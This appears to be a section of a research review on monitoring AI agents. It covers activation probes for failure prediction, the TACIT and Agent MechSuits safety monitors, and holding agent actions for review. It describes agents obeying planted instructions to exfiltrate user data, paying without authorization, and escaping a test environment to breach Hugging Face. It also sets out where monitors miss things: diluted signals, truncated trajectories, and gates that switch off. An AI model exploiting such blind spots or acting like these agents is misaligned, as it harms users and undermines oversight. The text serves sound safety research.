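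Equal allocation is a weaker comparison than it looks, because there was too little data to set all six gates to a high pass rate. The calibration tasks supplied about 160 runs for each combination of model and environment. By the formula above, a 99% pass rate requires at least 299 successful runs, so that setting always switched the gate off. The 98% setting requires 149, which was possible only if the agent almost never failed. Equal allocation therefore had to use either six gates at 95% or less or no gates. In tests of a single gate in TextCraft, the 95% setting passed about 97% of successful runs, so six such gates could lose up to 18% of them. With thousands of calibration runs, equal allocation could use six gates at 99% and might do much better.

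When the signal or the data are poor, the procedure stops very few runs. In ALFWorld, with a 95% target, it saved 10.7% of tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Stopping few runs is a sensible fallback when the aim is to save computation, but in a safety monitor, a gate that turns off for lack of data provides no protection.

Ruan and colleagues measured the savings in tokens, not time or money. They got the activations by replaying recorded runs through the models, so they didn't measure how much the probes would slow down a live agent.

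### Hard tasks or failing runs

A monitor can predict failure well without detecting anything about how a run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from the Django web framework. An agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a failure probability of 0.1, and every run of the second 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But because it gives every run of a task the same score, it can't distinguish failed runs from successful ones within either task, where its AUROC is 0.5.

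The usual *pooled* AUROC compares failed and successful runs regardless of their tasks. If $w$ is the share of those comparisons in which the model and task are the same, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

In the collections of runs Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, $w$ was below 0.0007, so run-specific information hardly affected the pooled figure. On one collection, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.5 within task.

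They then tested linear activation probes on coding runs recorded by Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had attempted the same 500 tasks up to ten times each. The probes were trained on activations from the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The mean within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Only one combination of layer and turn, with an AUROC of 0.551, was significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests.

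The comparison baseline used three measures of the run's length so far. On Laguna-XS.2, its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's, depending on the turn. Among attempts at the same task, the baseline's AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503. The probes' average was about 0.01 higher, but the standard error was about 0.02, so there is no good evidence that the probes were better than length at predicting which attempt would fail. The test was sensitive enough that a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 is unlikely for Laguna-XS.2, though it could have missed a weaker signal.

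The same thing happens in mathematical reasoning. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt an early activation probe that had looked successful in published work. After four tokens, it predicted correct answers with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496. If a data set has only one attempt per problem, $w$ is zero, and no pooled AUROC, however high, can show that the probe detects run-specific information.

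This makes Ruan and colleagues' early signal harder to interpret. They kept all attempts at a task in the same split, which prevented the probes from memorising individual tasks, but the probes could still have learned what difficult tasks have in common, such as long recipes in TextCraft. One would expect the AUROC of 0.86 after one round if difficulty were visible in the instructions. They had four or eight attempts at each task, enough to calculate a within-task AUROC wherever the outcomes differed, but they didn't report one.

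Still, the coding results don't establish what happened in TextCraft and WebShop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that it was easier to predict which runs of the same task would fail when the agent was weaker. Across 17 models on one set of benchmarks, within-task AUROC ranged from 0.832 for the weakest to below 0.5 for the two strongest. Ruan and colleagues' models had only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In WebShop, their probe for Qwen3-1.7B also improved greatly between rounds one and three, although the shopping request was available from the start. Some of that improvement probably reflects what happened during the run, but it could also reflect search results that reveal a hard task, or a change in which runs were still going.

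For the mix of tasks tested, the token savings hold even if the signal reflects the task's difficulty rather than how the run is going. If an agent nearly always fails at certain tasks, stopping those runs loses few successes. But a developer who knows that the signal is task difficulty could check before the first round and save all of the run's tokens. The same distinction matters for safety monitors, since some of them react to the request rather than to what the model does with it.

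### Whether stopping pays

Ruan and colleagues suggest spending the saved tokens on new attempts but didn't test this. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, simulated this with 147,002 recorded coding runs. Their monitors used text rather than activations. After 20,000 tokens, within-task AUROC was about 0.50, which is chance level. In their main collection of runs, it rose to 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

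In the simulation, the monitor could stop a run at 20,000 tokens and start another attempt at the same task, with both attempts sharing one token limit. Letting the first run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens on average in 216 of 224 configurations. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks using an average of 68,100 tokens, while restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7% using 69,900. Each new attempt had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the code again. Restarting low-scoring runs beat restarting the same number at random in two of the four settings, by up to 1.98 percentage points, but most of that gain came from which tasks the monitor chose. Srinivasan and colleagues note that activation probes might do better.

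Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be for early stopping to help, by simulating monitors of known accuracy. These could stop a run after five turns, freeing the saved tokens for other tasks. Early stopping improved on simply choosing tasks by their estimated difficulty and token use only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the token budget. The early monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55.

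### Predicting an edit before the agent makes it

A probe can also predict events that come before the final outcome of a run. Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an agent's code would pass its tests a given number of steps later, using two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The table gives approximate AUROC for Laguna-XS.2 at the best layer.

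| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the current code) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the activations carry information about edits up to roughly 25 steps before the agent makes them, but the forecast is weak that far ahead. If the scores for passing and failing code follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of passing code would catch about 13% of failing code at an AUROC of 0.55, and about 23% at 0.65.

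Some of the forecast's accuracy may come from the current code rather than future edits. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and the label stays the same until the code changes, so the code 25 steps later may be the code the agent already has. Task difficulty could also contribute. Silva and colleagues kept each task's runs in one split and checked that probes trained on shuffled labels fell to chance, but neither step rules out a probe that detects hard tasks. Accuracy levels off between 25 and 50 steps instead of falling to chance, which a lasting signal of difficulty would produce. Comparing attempts at the same task would show how much of the 0.55 or 0.65 comes from the agent's plans.

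## Judging tool calls one step at a time or over the whole run

An agent can complete its task and still do harm, so a safety monitor needs to do more than predict failure. In an example from *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays the right vendor the right amount. The payment is unsafe because the user authorized only a review. Yet no single message in the run looks harmful, and the same call would have been fine if the user had asked the agent to pay the bill.

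Jiao and Anderson call an action *unsafe tool use* when it doesn't fit the tool it calls, the agent's permissions, or the source of the instruction it follows. *Harmful content*, such as instructions for arming a drone, is visible in a single request or action.

To recognise unsafe tool use, a monitor has to consider a call together with what came before it. It can do this before the run ends, because the activation at the end of a proposed call can carry information from every earlier instruction, tool description and result. Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, judges a complete run once. Agent MechSuits, a system for agents that control a computer by typing commands, makes a judgement before each command.

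### Pairs that differ only in a tool's description

Jiao and Anderson first tested three *guard models*, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard-4B and LlamaGuard3-8B were built for ordinary conversations, and AgentDoG-4B was built for agents.

The test used 180 pairs of runs from TraceSafe, a collection of tool-calling trajectories. Both runs in a pair had identical messages and ended with an identical call, and differed only in the called tool's *schema*, the description of its parameters that the agent receives. In one pair, the agent logs in to Twitter for a user. The safe version of the tool has parameters called "username" and "password", each with a description. In the unsafe version they are called "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so the agent can't tell which one is for the password.

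A guard ranks a pair correctly if it gives the unsafe run the higher score, so random guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. All three guards performed at or below chance. On 258 pairs that differed in harmful content, they ranked more than 70% correctly.

The researchers then looked for the difference in the models' activations. At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of every run and averaged the differences within pairs:

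$$v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(a_i^{\text{unsafe}} - a_i^{\text{safe}}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of pairs used to estimate the direction $v$. After scaling $v$ to length 1, they scored each run in the remaining pairs by $v \cdot a$. These scores ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly using activations from the guards and up to 98% using activations from general-purpose models.

A further test compared editing the tool the agent called with making the same edit to a tool it never called. In Qwen3-4B, the readout ranked the edited run above the original 98.1% of the time when the edit was to the called tool, but only 54.4% of the time when it was to the uncalled one. The direction is therefore unlikely to be simply detecting a badly written schema, and the activations contain information about how the call relates to its tool. Each run ends with the call, so this information is available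 before the tool returns anything.

The comparison with the guards is uneven, because the researchers fitted the direction to the same kinds of edit that they tested it on, while the guards were not trained on those edits. The pairs are also quite unlike the invoice example, since none of them tests whether an agent has exceeded its permission. Nobody reran the agents after editing the schemas, so the "unsafe" label marks a hazard and not an observed leak or failure.

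Jiao and Anderson also found that the direction for unsafe tool use was nearly perpendicular to the one for harmful content, which suggests that a probe trained on one kind of harm could miss the other. A second test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. After the researchers removed the direction that separates all unsafe runs from safe ones, readouts for each kind of harm had an AUROC of only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other kind. But if the removed direction is the difference between the average unsafe run and the average safe run, what remains of the two kinds must on average point in opposite directions, so the method itself produces an AUROC below 0.5.

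### One verdict on a complete trajectory

TACIT passes a finished trajectory through a *frozen* model, whose weights stay fixed while the probe is trained. This doesn't have to be the model that runs the agent. Some of the test trajectories came from GPT-4o and o3-mini, while TACIT used activations from Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B as they processed those trajectories. A service can therefore use TACIT on agents whose activations it can't access, but this gives up activation monitoring's main saving in compute, because a second model has to process the whole trajectory.

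The selected probe combines last-token and mean pooling, but it pools the activations themselves instead of their scores. With $a_t$ for the activation at token $t$ of $n$, its score is

$$s = u \cdot a_n + v \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\right) + b$$

where $u$ and $v$ are two separate lists of weights. In Qwen3-4B, each activation has 2,560 numbers, so the probe has 5,121 trainable parameters including the constant. (The researchers also rescale each number before applying the weights, which the formula leaves out.)

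Since the probe is linear, averaging the activations first gives the same result as scoring every token with $v$ and averaging the scores. A 50-token payment call makes up 1% of the average in a 5,000-token run, so the second term can dilute its signal. The first term avoids this only if the model still represents the problem at the last token, which may come long after the payment, at the end of a polite summary. TACIT also reads at most 16,384 tokens and cuts the middle out of anything longer, so it could miss a harmful call there.

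TACIT took 40 milliseconds to read a trajectory with Qwen3-4B. AgentDoG took 53 and Qwen3Guard took 215, mainly because a guard has to generate its verdict one token at a time. In TACIT, a simple probe worked best at the 22nd of 36 layers, so a service could skip the remaining layers and save up to 39% of the model's computation.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

The researchers tested TACIT on six benchmarks with 9,487 runs in total, each labeled unsafe if any step was unsafe. They measured *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unsafe runs and one for finding safe runs. Suppose a test has 100 runs of each kind, and a monitor catches 60 unsafe runs but also flags 20 safe ones. Its F1 is about 0.67 for unsafe runs and 0.73 for safe ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.70, or 70 as a percentage.

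AgentDoG was the best guard, with a mean macro-F1 of 62.3 across the six benchmarks. TACIT's linear probe reached 80.7, and a refined version that combines the most informative numbers from many layers reached 86.2.

Most of this lead probably comes from the training data. TACIT was trained on other runs from the same six benchmarks, while the guards were tested as released. After full safety training on the same data, Qwen3-4B scored 84.2 with written verdicts, higher than the linear probe and two points below the refined version. A model's output can therefore express these risks after suitable training. TACIT's clearest advantage is that its linear probe took about a sixth as long to train.

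When the researchers also left each benchmark out of training in turn, the refined version averaged 65.7, compared with 61.1 for AgentDoG. The table gives macro-F1 on each benchmark, with TACIT applied to Qwen3-4B. The last column gives the expected score for labeling runs by coin toss, calculated from the share of unsafe runs.

| Benchmark | Refined TACIT, benchmark in training | Refined TACIT, benchmark left out | AgentDoG | Coin toss |
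|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 50.0 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 50.0 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 50.0 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 65.7 | 61.1 | 49.0 |

(The first column of results covers only the fifth of each benchmark that the researchers kept for testing, and the next two cover all of it.)

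TACIT did well on two unfamiliar benchmarks but only a little better than chance on most of the others. On TraceSafe it did no better than chance, even though a direction in the activations, derived from some of TraceSafe's matched pairs, had ranked 98% of other TraceSafe pairs correctly. Training on unsafe tool use in the other five benchmarks, such as following planted instructions and acting without permission, evidently did little to help the probe detect mismatches between a call and its schema. A developer would need labeled examples of each kind of misuse the monitor has to catch.

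In the AgentDojo runs, the researchers planted instructions in the data that an agent's tools returned, and labeled a run unsafe only if the agent carried them out. If the agent read the instructions but ignored them, the run counted as safe, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the planted text. Even with AgentDojo in its training data, TACIT reached only 76.9. None of these scores measures how many unsafe runs TACIT would catch at the very low false positive rates that a service needs.

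### Scores from an unfinished run

A verdict on a complete trajectory comes after the agent has acted, for example by paying an invoice. TACIT can also score an unfinished run, but Jiao and Anderson tested this on only two runs, both unsafe.

In the first, a user asks for a recent note about a budget. The note contains a planted request to email a week of the user's search history to an outside address, and the agent obeys. TACIT's score was 0.31 after the user's request and 0.98 once the agent had searched for the note. The alarm threshold was 0.5, so the alarm would have come before the agent retrieved the history or sent the email.

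In the second run, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes the stimulation without getting approval. The score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had done anything. It fell to 0.63 when the agent received the patient's feedback and rose to 0.90 when the agent proposed the new settings. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would have stopped the run at the first message. With a threshold of 0.85, it would not have stopped the run until the dangerous call, but two unsafe runs can't show how often that threshold would stop harmless ones.

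Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that the same early evidence appears in runs where the agent goes on to refuse, and they leave calibrating scores on partial runs to future work. They also list requirements for a proper test, including labels for individual steps, a way to inspect a proposed action before it runs, and a measure of how much useful work the monitor disrupts.

### A score before each command

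In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a data set with labels for individual steps. Three open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) attempted 98 malicious tasks and 96 ordinary ones on a command line inside an isolated container. In the malicious tasks, steps that directly carried out an attack were labeled harmful and refusals were labeled harmless. Every step of an ordinary task was labeled harmless. Keyword rules and two language models proposed the labels, and people corrected them.

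The probe reads one layer's activation at the last token of the context, just before the agent generates its next command, so its score is a forecast of that command. The context contains the task and all earlier commands with their results, which is the same history TACIT would have at that point. On tasks absent from the training data, the probe's accuracy at classifying the current step averaged 97.32% across the three models.

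That accuracy may overstate how well the probe can judge individual steps. An attack often includes steps that are harmless on their own, such as creating an empty script that the agent later fills with harmful code. Luo and colleagues left such steps out of the probe's examples unless they counted as attacks or refusals, so all the harmful examples come from malicious tasks, and the harmless ones come from ordinary tasks or refusals. Because the task's instructions stay in the context throughout, a probe could score very well by detecting a malicious request and whether the agent was refusing, without distinguishing one command from another. The researchers added harmless steps that resemble attacks, which should stop the probe from relying on the form of the commands, but it could still rely on the request.

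The agents also always generated the most likely next token, which makes their commands easier to predict than those of an agent that samples its tokens.

#### Forecasting one step further ahead

Luo and colleagues then tested whether the same probe could warn earlier by applying it to the step immediately before each harmful step and counting an alarm as correct. The highest accuracy was 96.77%, which would equal 30 correct answers out of 31.

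They call this evidence preliminary. As they describe it, the test contains only steps that came before an attack, so a probe that raised an alarm at every step would score 100%. The probe was also trained to recognise harm in the current step. An alarm one step early may mean that it detected the agent's plan or that it reacted to the malicious request. If it reacted to the request, it would also raise an alarm many steps earlier. Testing it on every step of the malicious tasks, including those that did not lead to an attack, would help separate these explanations. The test covers warnings only one step before an attack, so it provides no evidence about risks further ahead.

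#### Changing the command instead of stopping the agent

When the probe raises an alarm, Agent MechSuits steers the model before it writes the command. It finds the ten numbers in the activation that matter most to the probe and adds the same amount, $\alpha$, to each of them at every token of the context. The agent then proposes a command. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searches for the best value of $\alpha$ by rating the resulting commands from 0 to 10 for safety and utility, and the system keeps the command with the highest value of

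$$0.6 \times \text{safety} + 0.4 \times \text{utility}$$

This cut the average attack success rate by 72.63%. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the steering. The method adds the same amount to all ten numbers, regardless of whether a higher value of each one indicates more harm or less, so some of the changes may cancel out. Choosing the best of several commands would probably make the agent safer even if the changes were random. If a capable language model has to rate every candidate anyway, a service could use that model to block the harmful command.

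The formula can also favour a partly unsafe command over a refusal. A refusal rated 10 for safety and 0 for utility scores 6.0, while a command rated 6 for safety and 7 for utility scores 6.4.

Luo and colleagues tested the intervention on the first harmful step of each malicious task, so the 72.63% figure does not measure its effect on ordinary tasks. In an ordinary task, a false alarm from the probe may lead the system to replace a legitimate command with a less useful one. Such errors accumulate over a run, as they do across Ruan and colleagues' gates. The probe's overall error rate is 2.68%. If that share of harmless steps set off an alarm, and the errors were independent, about 42% of harmless 20-step tasks would trigger the intervention at least once. The true rate could be much lower, because the overall error rate also counts missed attacks.

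### Holding a call or reviewing it later

Steering is only one possible response to an alarm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, and that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task. A companion study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), describes a core approach to oversight in which monitors block an agent's actions before they cause harm.

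The surest way to act in time is to hold a call until the monitor has scored it. Even a slow check then finishes before the call can do harm, but every held call is delayed, including the harmless ones. If the agent continues while a monitor reviews its actions, there is no delay, but the service has to be able to undo any harmful action the monitor finds.

The choice therefore depends largely on whether an action is reversible. A service can restore an edited file if it has kept the earlier version, but it can't take back an email, and it may not be able to recover a payment. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is wrong and costs \$5,000 that nobody can recover, and a check catches 80% of these. Holding every payment for the check then saves an average of

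$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.8 \times \$5{,}000 = \$0.40$$

per payment. An automatic check that takes 40 milliseconds is easily worth that. A person who spends two minutes on each payment at \$30 an hour costs \$1, which is more than the check saves. If the automatic check sends only 1% of payments to that person, the average cost of their time falls to one cent.

An action can also become irreversible once the agent builds on it. For example, deleting a harmful script after the agent has run it doesn't undo its effects. A service could let reversible steps proceed and hold the next irreversible one until the monitor has cleared every step before it. In the budget example, the agent could search for the note and retrieve the history without delay, but it would have to wait before sending the email.

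OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent reviews actions before they run, but only if they would reach outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the rejected actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

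Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frequent requests frustrate users, who may then switch to a mode with no restrictions. Holding too many calls can therefore make an agent less safe. Whether an action crosses the sandbox boundary is only a rough guide to whether it can be undone, because an agent can destroy valuable files inside the sandbox, and many actions that cross the boundary are routine network requests.

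The reviewer is a language model that examines proposed actions, not an activation probe. A probe could do the first check with less compute. OpenAI monitors its own internal use of models this way, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

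In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI stated that its currently deployed monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This system monitors the models' written reasoning rather than their activations.

After an alert, the agent keeps running until someone acts. Under the same report's response rules, teams that receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds could issue another 180 in that time.
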